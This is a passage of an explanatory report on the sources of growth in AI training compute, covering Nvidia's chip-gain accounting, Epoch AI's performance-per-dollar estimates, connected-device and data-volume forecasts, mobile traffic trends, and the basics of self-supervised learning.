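A Blackwell GPU has two pieces of silicon, joined by a connection that carries 10 terabytes a second, so software can treat them as a single chip. The second piece doubles the speed per chip, but it also doubles the amount of silicon, so it does little to make computing cheaper.

Memory has been harder to improve. According to Dally's figures, a 32-bit multiplication uses 3.7 picojoules of energy, while fetching a 32-bit number from conventional external memory uses 640. High-bandwidth memory shortens the distance data travels by stacking memory chips right next to the processor, and connects them with thousands of wires. Nvidia first used it in 2016 in the P100, which had 16 gigabytes and could read 732 gigabytes a second. Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes and can read 8,000 gigabytes a second.

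Chips' arithmetic speed has grown faster than the speed at which they read memory. At full speed, the P100 did about 50 operations for every 16-bit number it could read from memory, while Blackwell Ultra does about 940 for every 4-bit number. If a program uses each number only a few times, most of the arithmetic units stand idle. This often happens when a language model writes an answer, because it has to read its stored numbers again for each token, a small unit of text such as a piece of a word.

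Peak speed can therefore be a poor guide to how useful a chip is. Epoch AI has built an index for inference that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. Judged by this index, counting operations understated recent progress in running AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps). Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

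Links between chips matter because the largest models don't fit on one GPU. Dally estimated in 2023 that a single copy of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, took up 20 GPUs. Engineers cut the big matrices into strips that neighboring GPUs multiply, and assign successive layers of the model to different GPUs. During training they also run many copies of the model, each on a different part of the data, and after every batch they combine what the copies have learned. The GPUs therefore exchange results constantly. Nvidia's link between GPUs carried 160 gigabytes a second on the P100 and carries 1,800 on Blackwell. Nvidia's switches also add up results on the way, which halves the traffic for that step.

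### Nvidia's account of a thousandfold gain

In his 2023 talk, Dally divided a thousandfold gain in the speed of a single chip into four factors. Nvidia calls this growth Huang's law, after its chief executive. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the analysis to Blackwell's B200, with a 5,000-fold gain. Both versions start from the K20X, a 2012 GPU.

| Source of the gain | K20X to H100, ten years | K20X to B200, twelve years |
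|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16 | 32 |
| Instructions that do more work | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 2 |
| Two pieces of silicon | – | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 |

This is a company's account of its own products, and it flatters the company's designers. The arithmetic is correct, since the K20X did 3.94 trillion operations a second, the H100 does 4,000 trillion (1,015 times as many) and the B200 does 20,000 trillion (5,076 times as many). The factor of 12.5 for bigger instructions is also close to the 14-fold energy saving in the earlier table.

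The comparison itself is more doubtful, because the operations differ. The K20X figure is for 32-bit numbers, the H100 figure for 8-bit and the B200 figure for 4-bit. The last two also assume that half the numbers are zeros, which the chips skip. With 16-bit numbers and no skipping, the H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second, or 250 times as many as the K20X. That is growth of 74% a year, close to what Del Sozzo and colleagues found for the fastest chips. They object to Huang's law because they say mixing number formats nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress.

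Transistor counts rose by much more than the small factor attributed to the manufacturing process. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces Tesla P100 Accelerator* lists 7.1 billion transistors for a top Nvidia chip of the K20X's generation. The H100 has 80 billion, 11 times as many. Dally (2026) explained in a lecture, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, that he had judged the process by performance per watt. That is reasonable when heat limits a chip, but it leaves out the extra transistors that Nvidia used to build the matrix units.

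The factor of 32 for shorter numbers looks too high. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, and if each doubles the speed, as in Epoch AI's rule, the gain is a factor of 8. Dally reasoned from the energy of a multiplication, which falls about fourfold with each halving. If the remaining factor of 4 came from the manufacturing process instead, the process contributed a factor of 12, close to the 15-fold rise in transistors per piece of silicon between the K20X's generation and the B200.

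An older study supports giving transistors more credit. In *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data*, Sun, Agostini and colleagues (2019) compared more than 4,000 processors and concluded that transistor scaling remained critical. They attributed the rise in GPU performance to higher clock frequencies, higher power limits and larger chips. Their data end before 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic became common in AI, and so exclude much of what Dally describes. Sun and colleagues expected design to matter more in future.

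Better software also adds to the growth in computing power. Dally reported results from MLPerf, a set of standard tests that time how long a system takes to train a model. The H100 was up to 6.7 times faster than its predecessor, the A100, had been in its first results two and a half years earlier. In the same period, better software alone made existing A100s up to 2.5 times faster.

### What a dollar buys

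A faster chip helps a buyer only if its price rises by less than its speed. Epoch AI measured this for 24 AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, and weighted each chip by how much buyers spent on it. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it calculated:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip i × units sold) / Σ (price of chip i × units sold)

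Performance here means a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the bits in each number. A chip that does 100 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores the same as one that does 200 trillion 8-bit operations. Prices are in constant 2025 dollars. The table gives figures for the last quarter of 2025, relative to the H100 at its 2025 price, which is set to 1.

| Chip | Performance per dollar | Share of spending |
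|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1.00 | 1% |
| Nvidia GB200 (Blackwell) | 1.76 | 26% |
| Nvidia GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 2.33 | 53% |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | 2% |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | 3% |
| All others | 2.42 | 15% |

The average of these values, weighted by share of spending, is 2.3. In the first quarter of 2023 it was 0.92, so a dollar bought about 2.5 times as much performance at the end of the period as at the beginning. The growth rate of 49% a year comes from an exponential trend that Epoch AI fitted to all 12 quarters. Its 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66%, which corresponds to a doubling time of 1.4 to 2.3 years.

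Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year before mid-2024 because most of the money went to the H100, whose price fell only from $30,000 to $28,000. By the end of 2025, Blackwell accounted for nearly 80% of spending. The 49% growth rate therefore comes largely from one change of chip generation. A confidence interval calculated from these 12 quarters can't be used to predict how large the next change will be or when it will come. Growth is slower in longer data series. According to Epoch AI's overview of AI chips, performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, which is 32% a year.

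The study uses peak speeds from specification sheets, but real programs reach only a fraction of those speeds, depending on memory, links and software. It counts the price of the chip or module, not the rest of the server. It assigns most chips a single price throughout, so it misses later discounts.

The very good figures for Google and Amazon need particular caution. Neither company sold its chips directly in this period, so Epoch AI used what they pay the firms that make the chips for them, whereas Nvidia's prices include its large profit margin. Part of the TPU's advantage is therefore the difference between wholesale and retail prices, and a customer who rents a TPU from Google doesn't get all of it. But Google does save this money, and the difference shows how far competition could in principle lower Nvidia's prices without any technical progress.

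### From the P100 to the GB300

Epoch AI also compares two Nvidia chips nine years apart. The P100 of 2016 does 18.7 trillion 16-bit operations a second, according to NVIDIA's data sheet, and the GB300 of 2025 does 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations. On Epoch AI's measure:

performance ratio = (15,000 × 4) / (18.7 × 16) ≈ 200

After inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did, but it gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar. That is growth of 49% a year over nine years, the same rate as in the sales-weighted study. A different pair of chips would give a somewhat different rate.

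The P100 has 15.3 billion transistors and the GB300 has 208 billion, 13.6 times as many. The rest of the 200-fold gain, a factor of about 15, comes from higher performance per transistor. This includes the effects of matrix units, dropping most of the 64-bit hardware, faster clocks, and anything else that gets more work from the same number of transistors. On a logarithmic scale, the extra transistors account for about half of the total gain.

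A buyer in 2025 got 13.6 times as many transistors for 5.5 times the price, or about 2.5 times as many per dollar. The 37-fold gain in computing power per dollar is therefore the product of a 2.5-fold gain from cheaper transistors and a 15-fold gain from better use of them. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper transistors account for a quarter of the gain. This split is rough because the price of a GB300 also covers its memory and Nvidia's profit, but it fits the evidence that the cost of a transistor has barely fallen for a decade.

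The GB300 performs 800 times as many operations per second as the P100, but on numbers a quarter as long. Epoch AI's measure multiplies operations per second by the number of bits, so it shows a 200-fold gain. This is a sensible precaution against counting easier work as more work, but someone whose model runs just as well in 4 bits gets the full 800-fold gain.

The measure can also overstate growth. The GB300 does 50% more 4-bit operations than the GB200, but Nvidia's table lists the same 8-bit speed, 5,000 trillion operations a second, for the GB200's Blackwell chip and the GB300's Blackwell Ultra chip. The GB300 is therefore worse value than the cheaper GB200 for work that needs 8 bits. Refitting the trend in Epoch AI's quarterly figures with the GB300 counted at its 8-bit speed lowers the growth rate from 49% to about 40% a year. The lower rate is probably the better estimate for training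 in 8-bit or 16-bit numbers.

### Chips and money in the growth of training compute

Training compute grows as spending rises and as each dollar buys more compute. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, spending grows by a factor of 3.5 a year and compute per dollar by a factor of 1.49. Multiplied together, these give 5.2, close to the observed fivefold yearly growth, for which Epoch AI's summary of its findings gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6. The natural logarithms of the two factors are 1.25 and 0.40, so better chips account for 0.40 out of 1.65, or about 24% of the growth, and higher spending accounts for the rest.

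Two well-known models can be used to check this estimate. In Epoch AI's table of training costs, OpenAI's GPT-3 of May 2020 took 3.1 × 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and cost about $2 million. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP and cost about $500 million. Computation rose about 1,600-fold and the cost rose about 250-fold, so each dollar bought about 6.5 times as much computation. On a logarithmic scale, that gain per dollar again accounts for a quarter of the growth in computation. The cost figures are rounded to a single digit, so the close match is partly luck.

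If cheaper transistors supply about a quarter of the gain in computing power per dollar, as in the P100–GB300 comparison, and that gain supplies about a quarter of the growth in training compute, then they account for about 6% of that growth. This is the direct contribution of Moore's law in its original sense, as a law about cost. Moore's law also contributed indirectly, because designers could not have built today's matrix units with the transistors of 2016.

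The estimates in this calculation cover different periods, 2023 to 2025 for the 1.49 and 2020 onward for the 5. Using the 40% a year for 8-bit work instead of 49% lowers the chips' share to about a fifth. The cost trend is less certain. Epoch AI's page on training costs, whose data go back to 2016, gives growth of 2.4-fold a year rather than 3.5-fold. Multiplying that by 1.49 gives only 3.6, which would leave a good part of the fivefold growth unexplained. The higher figure fits recent language models better, as growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4 was 2.9-fold a year. With either figure, higher spending contributes more than better chips.

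"Money" here also covers longer training runs. Epoch AI estimates a run's cost from the share of the chips' working life that it uses, so a run that takes twice as long on the same chips costs twice as much. A company can therefore increase its training compute for a while by keeping its existing chips on one job for longer, without buying new ones.

Epoch AI separately splits the growth in training compute since 2018 into the number of chips, which rose 1.69-fold a year, the length of training runs (1.53-fold) and the speed of each chip (1.41-fold). On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 41% of the growth, longer runs 33% and faster chips 27%. Unlike the 24% above, the 27% measures speed per chip without accounting for the fact that faster chips cost more. Companies can't lengthen training runs indefinitely, and Epoch AI expects this source of growth to end around 2027.

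Dally's own split gives chips a much larger role. In his 2026 lecture he said training compute grew 10 million times from 2012 to 2024, with a factor of 5,000 from faster single GPUs and a factor of 2,000 from using many GPUs in parallel. On a logarithmic scale, chips account for 53% of that growth. This share is too high for training, because it uses the B200's peak speed with 4-bit numbers and skipped zeros, while developers still trained the large models of 2024 mostly with longer numbers. But chips did contribute more in the years when Nvidia was first adapting them to AI. Dally's period includes the jump in speed from the arrival of matrix units in 2017, which Epoch AI's period leaves out. When Epoch AI starts its series in 2017 instead of 2018, the growth in speed per chip rises from 1.4-fold to 1.6-fold a year.

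## How many devices are connected and how much data they produce

According to the popular forecast, cheap chips run AI and also go into thermostats, cars and factory machines, which produce data for AI to learn from. Nobody keeps a register of these devices, so the totals people quote are estimates by market research firms.

### What counts as a connected device

IoT Analytics' *State of IoT 2025* (2025) puts the number of connected devices at 21.1 billion at the end of 2025, up 14% in a year. Transforma Insights, a rival firm, puts it at 21.3 billion. The figures are close partly by luck, because the two firms count different things.

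IoT Analytics' *Connected IoT device market update* (2024) doesn't count phones, computers or simple one-way tags such as RFID chips. Wired sensors usually reach the internet through a gateway, a box that collects the signals of many sensors. The most important counting rule is that IoT Analytics includes the gateway but not the wired sensors behind it. Its total for 2023 was 16.6 billion devices, including 0.7 billion wired gateways. Another 23.4 billion wired sensors, cameras and other machines were behind those gateways, about 33 for each gateway. Including them would have raised the total to 40 billion.

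A factory with one gateway and a hundred wired gauges therefore counts as one device. If the owner replaced the gauges with wireless ones, the factory would count as about a hundred devices, though it would measure nothing new. Some of the growth in the total may come from such changes.

Transforma Insights counts "remote sensing and actuating devices" and the gateways that serve them. The devices include electricity meters, security cameras, televisions, smartwatches and electronic shelf labels, the small screens that show prices in shops. In *Global IoT connections will grow from 21 billion in 2025* (2026), the company expects the largest groups in 2035 to be stock-keeping devices, mainly shelf labels, and audio-visual equipment such as televisions and speakers. These mostly receive data. A supermarket could connect 50,000 price labels without adding any sensors, so these devices do little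 to support Son's idea that connected devices will be the eyes of AI.

The firms also disagree about who owns the devices. Transforma Insights expects consumers to have 56% of them in 2035. *IoT market outlook to 2035* (2026), from GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' trade association, puts the business share at 69%, which leaves 31% for consumers.

Counts of connections over mobile networks differ widely, even though these should be the easiest to count because an operator manages each one. Transforma Insights puts the number at 2.4 billion at the end of 2025. *Cellular connected IoT devices to hit 6.5bn by 2030* (Rogerson, 2026) cites a figure of 4.2 billion from the research firm Berg Insight. Ericsson's half-yearly *Mobility Report* (2026) gives 4.5 billion, and IoT Analytics gives 4.7 billion.

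Most of this gap is in China. IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025), which carries IoT Analytics' data, attributes 74% of the world's 4.1 billion cellular connections in 2024 to three Chinese operators. That is about 3 billion, which leaves about 1.1 billion for all other operators. Transforma Insights places 54% of its 2.4 billion connections in China, or about 1.3 billion, which also leaves about 1.1 billion for the rest of the world. Perhaps the Chinese operators' totals include many connections that nobody uses any more. Transforma Insights' estimate would leave those out because it starts from the number of meters, cars and trackers.

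### A doubling every eight or nine years

Transforma Insights forecasts 48.1 billion devices in 2035. The implied growth factor and doubling time are:

g = (48.1 / 21.3)^(1/10) ≈ 1.085

doubling time = ln 2 / ln 1.085 ≈ 8.5 years

In the yearly figures, growth in the number of devices slows every year, from 10.3% in 2026 to 7.1% in 2035. The number added each year rises only from 2.2 billion to 3.2 billion, so growth is close to linear. If training compute for leading language models kept growing at its recent rate of 5 times a year, it would increase almost 900,000-fold by the time the number of devices doubled.

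The number of connected devices in use grows by less than the number sold because many new devices replace old ones. Transforma Insights estimates that manufacturers shipped about 5 billion devices in 2025, but the number in use rose by only 2.2 billion. The other 2.8 billion replaced devices that owners had stopped using. The firm expects shipments of 10.4 billion in 2035, of which about 7.2 billion will be replacements.

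Other forecasters are more optimistic about the next few years. IoT Analytics expects the number of devices to grow 13.2% a year to 39 billion in 2030. Ericsson expects 47.1 billion in 2031, compared with Transforma Insights' forecast of 36.1 billion for that year. But IoT Analytics also expects growth to slow after 2030, because there will be fewer unconnected things worth connecting. It forecasts a little over 50 billion devices in 2035. GSMA Intelligence forecasts 40.8 billion in 2030 and 52.9 billion in 2035. Both forecasts imply growth of only about 5% a year in the early 2030s. IoT Analytics thinks AI will increase demand for data from devices, but it still doesn't forecast faster growth than the 14% of 2025.

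### Fifty billion by 2020

These forecasts deserve some suspicion, because most earlier ones were too high. In 2010 Ericsson predicted 50 billion connected devices by 2020, and Cisco, another maker of network equipment, soon popularized the same number. Both companies included phones and computers. In 2015 Ericsson cut its forecast for 2020 to 26 billion, Total Telecom reported, but still described the world as "well on the way" to 50 billion. IoT Analytics estimated the 2020 total at 21.7 billion, of which 11.7 billion were connected devices in the narrower sense (McKendrick, 2020, *IoT-Connected Devices Now Outnumber Non-Connected*). Ericsson's original forecast was more than twice the estimated total, and its 2015 forecast was still 20% too high.

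The research firm IDC forecast in 2019 that connected devices would produce 79.4 zettabytes of data in 2025. The best-known version of this forecast puts the number of devices at 41.6 billion, but an IDC blog post gives 55.9 billion for the same amount of data, or more than 150 billion including RFID tags. Even 41.6 billion is about twice what the other firms now estimate for 2025. GSMA Intelligence's *IoT* came closer, forecasting 25.2 billion.

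IoT Analytics compared its total for 2025 with its 2018 forecast and found the total was about 400 million devices lower, an error of 2%. The comparison leaves out the firm's later forecast of 30 billion devices within five years, which McKendrick reported in December 2020. That forecast was about 9 billion too high, although the firm had two more years of data. IoT Analytics lowered its outlook again in 2023 and 2024.

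SoftBank's forecast of 275 billion devices in 2035 was the boldest. It built on a prediction Ericsson made in June 2016. Satellite Markets' *Internet of Things to Overtake Mobile Phones by 2018* (2016) reported that Ericsson expected the number of devices to grow 23% a year until 2021. The rest of SoftBank's curve requires growth of 22.7% a year, so SoftBank apparently extended Ericsson's growth rate for another 14 years. The curve passes through about 36 billion devices in 2025.

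| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Target year | Forecast (billions) | Later estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ericsson, all devices | 2010 | 2020 | 50 | 21.7 |
| Ericsson, all devices | 2015 | 2020 | 26 | 21.7 |
| SoftBank, point on its curve | 2016 | 2025 | 36 | 21–22 |
| IoT Analytics | 2018 | 2025 | 21.5 | 21.1 |
| GSMA Intelligence | 2018 | 2025 | 25.2 | 21–22 |
| IDC | 2019 | 2025 | 41.6 or 55.9 | 21–22 |
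| IoT Analytics | 2020 | 2025 | 30 | 21.1 |

To reach 275 billion by 2035, the number of devices would have to grow 29% a year for ten years, more than twice as fast as it grew in 2025. SoftBank's cumulative total of a trillion devices from 2016 to 2035 is even less likely to be reached. Transforma Insights' shipment figures add up to roughly 80 billion devices for 2025 to 2035. Even if manufacturers had shipped 5 billion a year from 2016 to 2024, the total would be about 125 billion, an eighth of a trillion.

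Growth forecasts should be compared with counts that use the same definition of a device as their starting figures. Wired sensors alone would have more than doubled the total for 2023, so including them would make some of these forecasts look more accurate. But SoftBank's starting figure of 4.6 billion devices in 2015 can hardly have included every wired sensor in the world's factories.

### Why people connected fewer things

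The price of chips was probably not the main obstacle. Ericsson puts a basic module for connecting a device to a mobile network at a few dollars. Rogerson reports that operators earned an average of €0.31 a month from each cellular connection in 2025, 7% less than the year before. At these prices, cheaper modules or connections won't change many decisions about whether to connect a device.

The larger costs come from everything around the chip. Someone has to install the device, often in a place that is hard to reach. An hour of a technician's time can easily cost more than the module, and Moore's law doesn't make that labor cheaper. A sensor without mains power also needs a battery. If all of SoftBank's 275 billion devices ran on batteries that lasted ten years, people would have to change about 75 million batteries every day.

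Attackers may be able to break into any connected device, so its owner has to keep its software up to date for as long as it stays connected. Malware attacks on connected devices rose 400% in a year, according to a count by the security group ThreatLabz that IoT Analytics cites. Britain and the European Union now require minimum security standards. These rules are sensible, but they add to the cost of cheap devices.

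Buyers also have to know what they will gain. By 2019 more than 620 companies were offering platforms to manage connected devices and their data, according to IoT Analytics (2026), and many customers had begun to doubt that general-purpose platforms paid for themselves. Many suppliers then merged or left the market. The clearest successes were products with a specific use, such as smart electricity meters, which utilities can read without sending anyone out. Practically every electricity customer in Canada, China, France and Saudi Arabia now has one, so those countries have few meters left to connect.

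IoT Analytics blamed chip shortages, high interest rates and the weak Chinese economy when it lowered its forecasts in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 it again cited weak demand in China, along with delayed corporate investment. These factors may well explain why recent totals came in a few hundred million short, but they can't explain the failure of the 50-billion forecast, because the chip shortage only began around the end of 2020. Installation and upkeep costs, and the lack of a clear return, better explain the shortfalls over the whole period.

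### From the sensor to the hard disk

The number of devices is a poor guide to the amount of data, because devices differ enormously in how much they record. A sensor turns a physical quantity, such as temperature, into a voltage. A converter then samples the voltage, which means measuring it at regular intervals and recording each measurement as a number. The faster the quantity changes, the more often the converter has to sample it. Capturing a vibration requires more than two samples per cycle, so a sensor that detects worn bearings from vibrations of up to almost 10,000 cycles a second needs about 20,000 samples a second.

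The figures below are for typical settings, and a full-HD frame here has 1920 × 1080 points with 3 bytes of color each.

| Device | What it records | Data per day |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer | 2 bytes a minute | 2.9 kilobytes |
| Vibration sensor | 2 bytes, 20,000 times a second | 3.5 gigabytes |
| Camera, before compression | 25 full-HD frames a second | 13,400 gigabytes |
| Camera, after compression | 4 megabits a second | 43 gigabytes |

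After sampling, the processor in the device or a nearby gateway filters out data that nobody is likely to need. A thermometer can send nothing until the temperature changes by half a degree. A vibration sensor can calculate the strength of the vibration at a hundred frequencies and send only those hundred numbers every ten minutes, which cuts its output from 3.5 gigabytes a day to 29 kilobytes. A camera's compression stores mostly the differences between one frame and the next, and many cameras record only when something moves. More elaborate filtering, such as recognizing a face and sending only a name, usually works best with a dedicated AI processor. IoT Analytics estimates that fewer than 1% of connected devices had one in December 2025, but expects the share to rise quickly.

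The device then sends the remaining data. IDC divides the route into the endpoint (the device itself), the edge (such as a gateway or a server in a shop) and the core (a data center). Data can stop at any of them. Radio uses a lot of a small battery's energy, so battery-powered sensors send short messages and sleep in between. *Operators must adapt their strategies to capture growing high-bandwidth IoT connectivity revenue* (Saunders, 2026) describes a market that has split into a high-value part that sends a lot of data and a low-value part that sends very little.

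Finally, someone has to decide whether to keep the data. A security camera's recorder typically overwrites its oldest footage after a few weeks, unless someone saves a clip. The camera in the table produces almost 16 terabytes a year, but with a 30-day limit, its recorder needs only 1.3 terabytes of disk space.

The table also shows why IDC found that most of the data comes from cameras. One camera produces as much data as 15 million thermometers. If all 21 billion connected devices were thermometers, together they would produce only as much data as about 1,400 cameras. A forecast of data therefore depends almost entirely on the number of cameras and their resolution, and a few billion more meters and light bulbs would hardly change it.

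At 4 megabits a second, it would take about five billion cameras recording day and night to produce the 79.4 zettabytes that IDC forecast for 2025. Transforma Insights does not list surveillance among the groups it expects to have more than three billion devices even in 2035. Unless the average camera records at a much higher rate, IDC probably overestimated the data as well as the devices.

### 218 zettabytes a year

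IDC also estimates how much data the world creates in total, including everything people watch, write and copy. Larini, in *Flying Blind in a 17 PB/s Data Storm*, a presentation by IDC's chief executive, gives 6.9 petabytes a second for 2025 and 17.1 for 2029. A petabyte is a million gigabytes, and a year has about 31.5 million seconds:

2025: 6.9 × 10^15 × 31.5 × 10^6 ≈ 218 × 10^21 bytes, or 218 zettabytes

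2029: 17.1 × 10^15 × 31.5 × 10^6 ≈ 540 × 10^21 bytes, or 540 zettabytes

That is about 2.5-fold growth in four years, or 25% a year, a doubling every three years. At that rate, data would grow much faster than the number of devices but much more slowly than training compute.

Larini estimates that a tenth of this data is original and the rest is copies, which would mean about 22 zettabytes of original content in 2025. If a million households stream the same film, IDC's total includes it a million times, but a model learns nothing more from training on a second copy.

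IDC estimated that the world created or copied 64.2 zettabytes of data in 2020 but still had less than 2% of it, or at most 1.3 zettabytes, in 2021, according to Digitalisation World's *Data storage crisis ahead?*. The rest included video streams that weren't kept after viewing and temporary files that newer data soon replaced. The world's storage devices could hold only 6.7 zettabytes. IDC expected their capacity to grow by 19.2% a year and data by 23%, so the share that could be stored would shrink. IDC thought companies would store more if they could show that analyzing old data was worthwhile, but most had not done so.

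The share of all data that people keep as original content may differ from 0.2%, the product of the two shares, because companies and families choose what to save. They may prefer originals, or they may save five backups of the same photographs.

IDC models all its figures by estimating how many devices of each kind exist, how much people use them and how many bytes each use creates. Its 2021 forecast implied about 181 zettabytes for 2025, and the figure is now 218. Because IDC also changes the model between editions, an outsider can't tell whether the world produced 20% more data than IDC expected or IDC changed its assumptions. Larini's presentation advertises a product for coping with too much data, so IDC has no reason to make the total look small.

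### What mobile networks carry

Mobile traffic is a useful check because the data passes through equipment that operators own and monitor. Ericsson estimates the world total from its customers' networks and other data, and checks it against measurements. The total includes home internet connections that use the mobile network instead of a cable. In the third quarter of 2026 it reached 229 exabytes (0.229 zettabytes) a month, 22% more than a year earlier, according to Telecompaper's *Global mobile data traffic up 22% in Q3* (2026). In 2025, mobile networks carried about 2.2 zettabytes, or 1% of the data IDC says the world created. Fixed lines carry more, but much of the data in IDC's total probably never leaves the device or building where it originates.

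The growth rate of 22% is close to the 25% in IDC's model, but it used to be far higher. Mobile data traffic grew almost 300-fold in the decade to 2021, or 77% a year, according to Computer Weekly's *5G becomes the fastest-deployed mobile generation to date*. A chart in *Mobile data traffic* (2025), by the Swiss telecoms regulator ComCom, shows growth of nearly 100% in 2018. Growth was just under 70% by the third quarter of 2019, according to IEEE Techblog's *Ericsson’s Modest 5G Traffic Forecast Miss* (2026), and fell below 20% in early 2025. The doubling time has therefore lengthened from 1.3 years in 2019 to about 3.5 years now.

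The slowdown has paused. Ericsson's *Continued strong growth of mobile network data traffic in Q2 2026* (2026) reports that the growth rate has risen slightly since the start of 2025, mainly because of India and North America. In absolute terms, traffic grew more in 2025 than in any earlier year. But Ericsson expects traffic to reach 582 exabytes a month in 2032, which would require growth of only 14% to 16% a year.

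Ericsson has also compared its November 2019 forecast with what had happened by the end of 2025. Every row of this table except the one for cellular connected devices comes from that review, as summarized by IEEE Techblog. The row for cellular connected devices uses the original forecast, as reported in the Daily News (2019), and Ericsson's latest count.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Forecast in 2019 | Outcome | Difference |
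|---|---|---|---|
| Data per smartphone (gigabytes a month) | 24 | 22 | −8% |
| Mobile data, without home internet (exabytes a month) | 160 | 146 | −9% |
| Mobile data, with home internet (exabytes a month) | 213 | 203 | −5% |
| 5G subscriptions (billions) | 2.6 | 2.96 | +14% |
| Smartphone subscriptions (billions) | 7.4 | 7.47 | +1% |
| Cellular connected devices (billions) | 5.0 | 4.5 | −10% |

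This is very good for a six-year forecast, and far better than Ericsson's forecast of 50 billion devices. Ericsson correctly predicted how many people would have phones but overestimated how much data each phone would use. It says this was because new devices and services did not arrive or spread as it had expected. One example is augmented reality, which overlays digital images on the user's surroundings.

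Ericsson had earlier underestimated how much data phones would use. In 2011 it expected the average phone on a 4G network to use 0.8 gigabytes a month by 2016, but the real figure was 1.9, according to 6GWorld's *Ericsson Report Sheds Light on Mobility Progress Over the Decade*. In 2015 it expected 8.5 gigabytes by 2021, but the real figure was 11.4. People watched more video on their phones than Ericsson had expected, though they put fewer chips in household objects.

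Mobile traffic is a much weaker indicator of how much data connected devices produce. Video makes up about 77% of mobile traffic, and roughly 90% of all mobile data is downloaded. Users and devices upload only about 23 exabytes a month, including every photo and video call sent from a phone. Connected devices' share of those uploads could double without visibly changing Ericsson's total for mobile traffic. Most connected devices also don't use mobile networks. IoT Analytics finds that 56% of connections use Wi-Fi or Bluetooth.

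If devices start to send much more data, the change should show up first in the uplink, the traffic from users and devices to the network. Ericsson studied 55 operators in 2025 and found uplink traffic growing faster than downlink traffic at 43 of them. AI applications may be one reason, because people send them pictures and recordings as well as questions. On one network Ericsson measured in autumn 2026, 30% of AI application traffic was uplink, compared with about 10% of mobile traffic in general. But these applications made up only 0.31% of the network's data.

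Smart glasses could add much more data. Ericsson (2026) describes an AI assistant that remembers what its user has seen. If a pair of glasses sent one to three compressed pictures a second for an hour a day, it could send tens of gigabytes a month, at least as much as the 22 gigabytes an average smartphone now uses in total.

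## How machines learn without human labels

Supervised learning, the usual method of training, needs examples paired with the right answers, called labels, which people had to write. For a long time, unlabeled data such as years of footage from a street camera was therefore of little use for training. In the image-recognition contest that impressed both Son and the White House's advisers, programs learned from about 1.2 million photographs that people had sorted by hand into 1,000 categories. Labels for X-rays or contracts cost far more, because only specialists can write them.

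People can't label data by hand at the scale used to train current models. The Chinese electronics maker Xiaomi trained its largest 2026 model on 30 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). A person labeling one token a second, day and night, would need about 950,000 years to label them all. Developers instead use autonomous learning, in which a model learns without human labels. It can do this by predicting hidden parts of raw data, or by trial and error with automatic scoring.

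### Predicting hidden data

Self-supervised learning takes its answers from the data itself. The computer hides part of an example, the model predicts that part, and a formula measures the error. The computer then adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, in the direction that makes the error smaller. For language models the hidden part is usually the next token. Over a text of N tokens, the error, or loss, is:

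loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token t, given all the tokens before it)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. The loss is zero if every such probability is 1, and it grows as they fall.

Suppose the next word in a text after "The cat slept on the" is "mat", and the model gives "floor" a probability of 50%, "roof" 30% and "mat" 20%. The loss for this word is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. The model gives each word a score, and the word's probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. The loss falls fastest if the score of "mat" rises in proportion to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, while the other two fall in proportion to their probabilities, 0.5 and 0.3. With a step size of 0.5, the scores change by +0.40, −0.25 and −0.15. The probability of "mat" rises to 32% and the loss drops to 1.15. In a real model the computer changes the scores indirectly, by working backward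 through the layers to find how each weight affected them and then adjusting all the weights slightly.

The same method works on a signal from a sensor. Suppose an electricity meter takes a reading every five minutes, and a refrigerator makes the power alternate between 90 and 5 watts:

90, 90, 5, 5, 90, 90, [5, 5], 90, 90

The computer hides the two readings in brackets, and the model fills them in. For numbers, the usual loss is the average squared error. A model that draws a straight line across the gap predicts 90 and 90, for a loss of 85², or 7,225. One that has learned the pattern might predict 10 and 8, for a loss of (5² + 3²) / 2 = 17. Over months of readings, training pushes the model toward the household's daily and weekly patterns, even though nobody has labeled the refrigerator's readings. Engineers have to choose the gap carefully. If they hid a single reading of a slowly changing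 temperature, a straight line would fill it almost perfectly and the model would learn little else.

Nobody labels anything in either example, but a person did write "mat" in the first. Xiaomi lists web pages, books, academic papers and code among its sources. Pictures often already have labels too. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek reports training the image-reading part of its model on about 47 billion pictures, about 40,000 times as many as in the old contest. Each came with a short description attached by a web author, and people wrote many of these descriptions for reasons other than training AI.

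The volume of training text is small compared with what connected devices produce. At roughly four bytes a token, the 27 trillion tokens in the text-only stage of Xiaomi's training come to about 100 terabytes, as much as seven of the security cameras described earlier produce in a year. A model can learn so much from each byte of text because the writers have already condensed their knowledge into it.

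### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning needs a score instead of an example to copy. The model acts and receives a score, and the computer then adjusts the weights so that actions that led to high scores become more likely. Games suited the method because their rules determine who has won.

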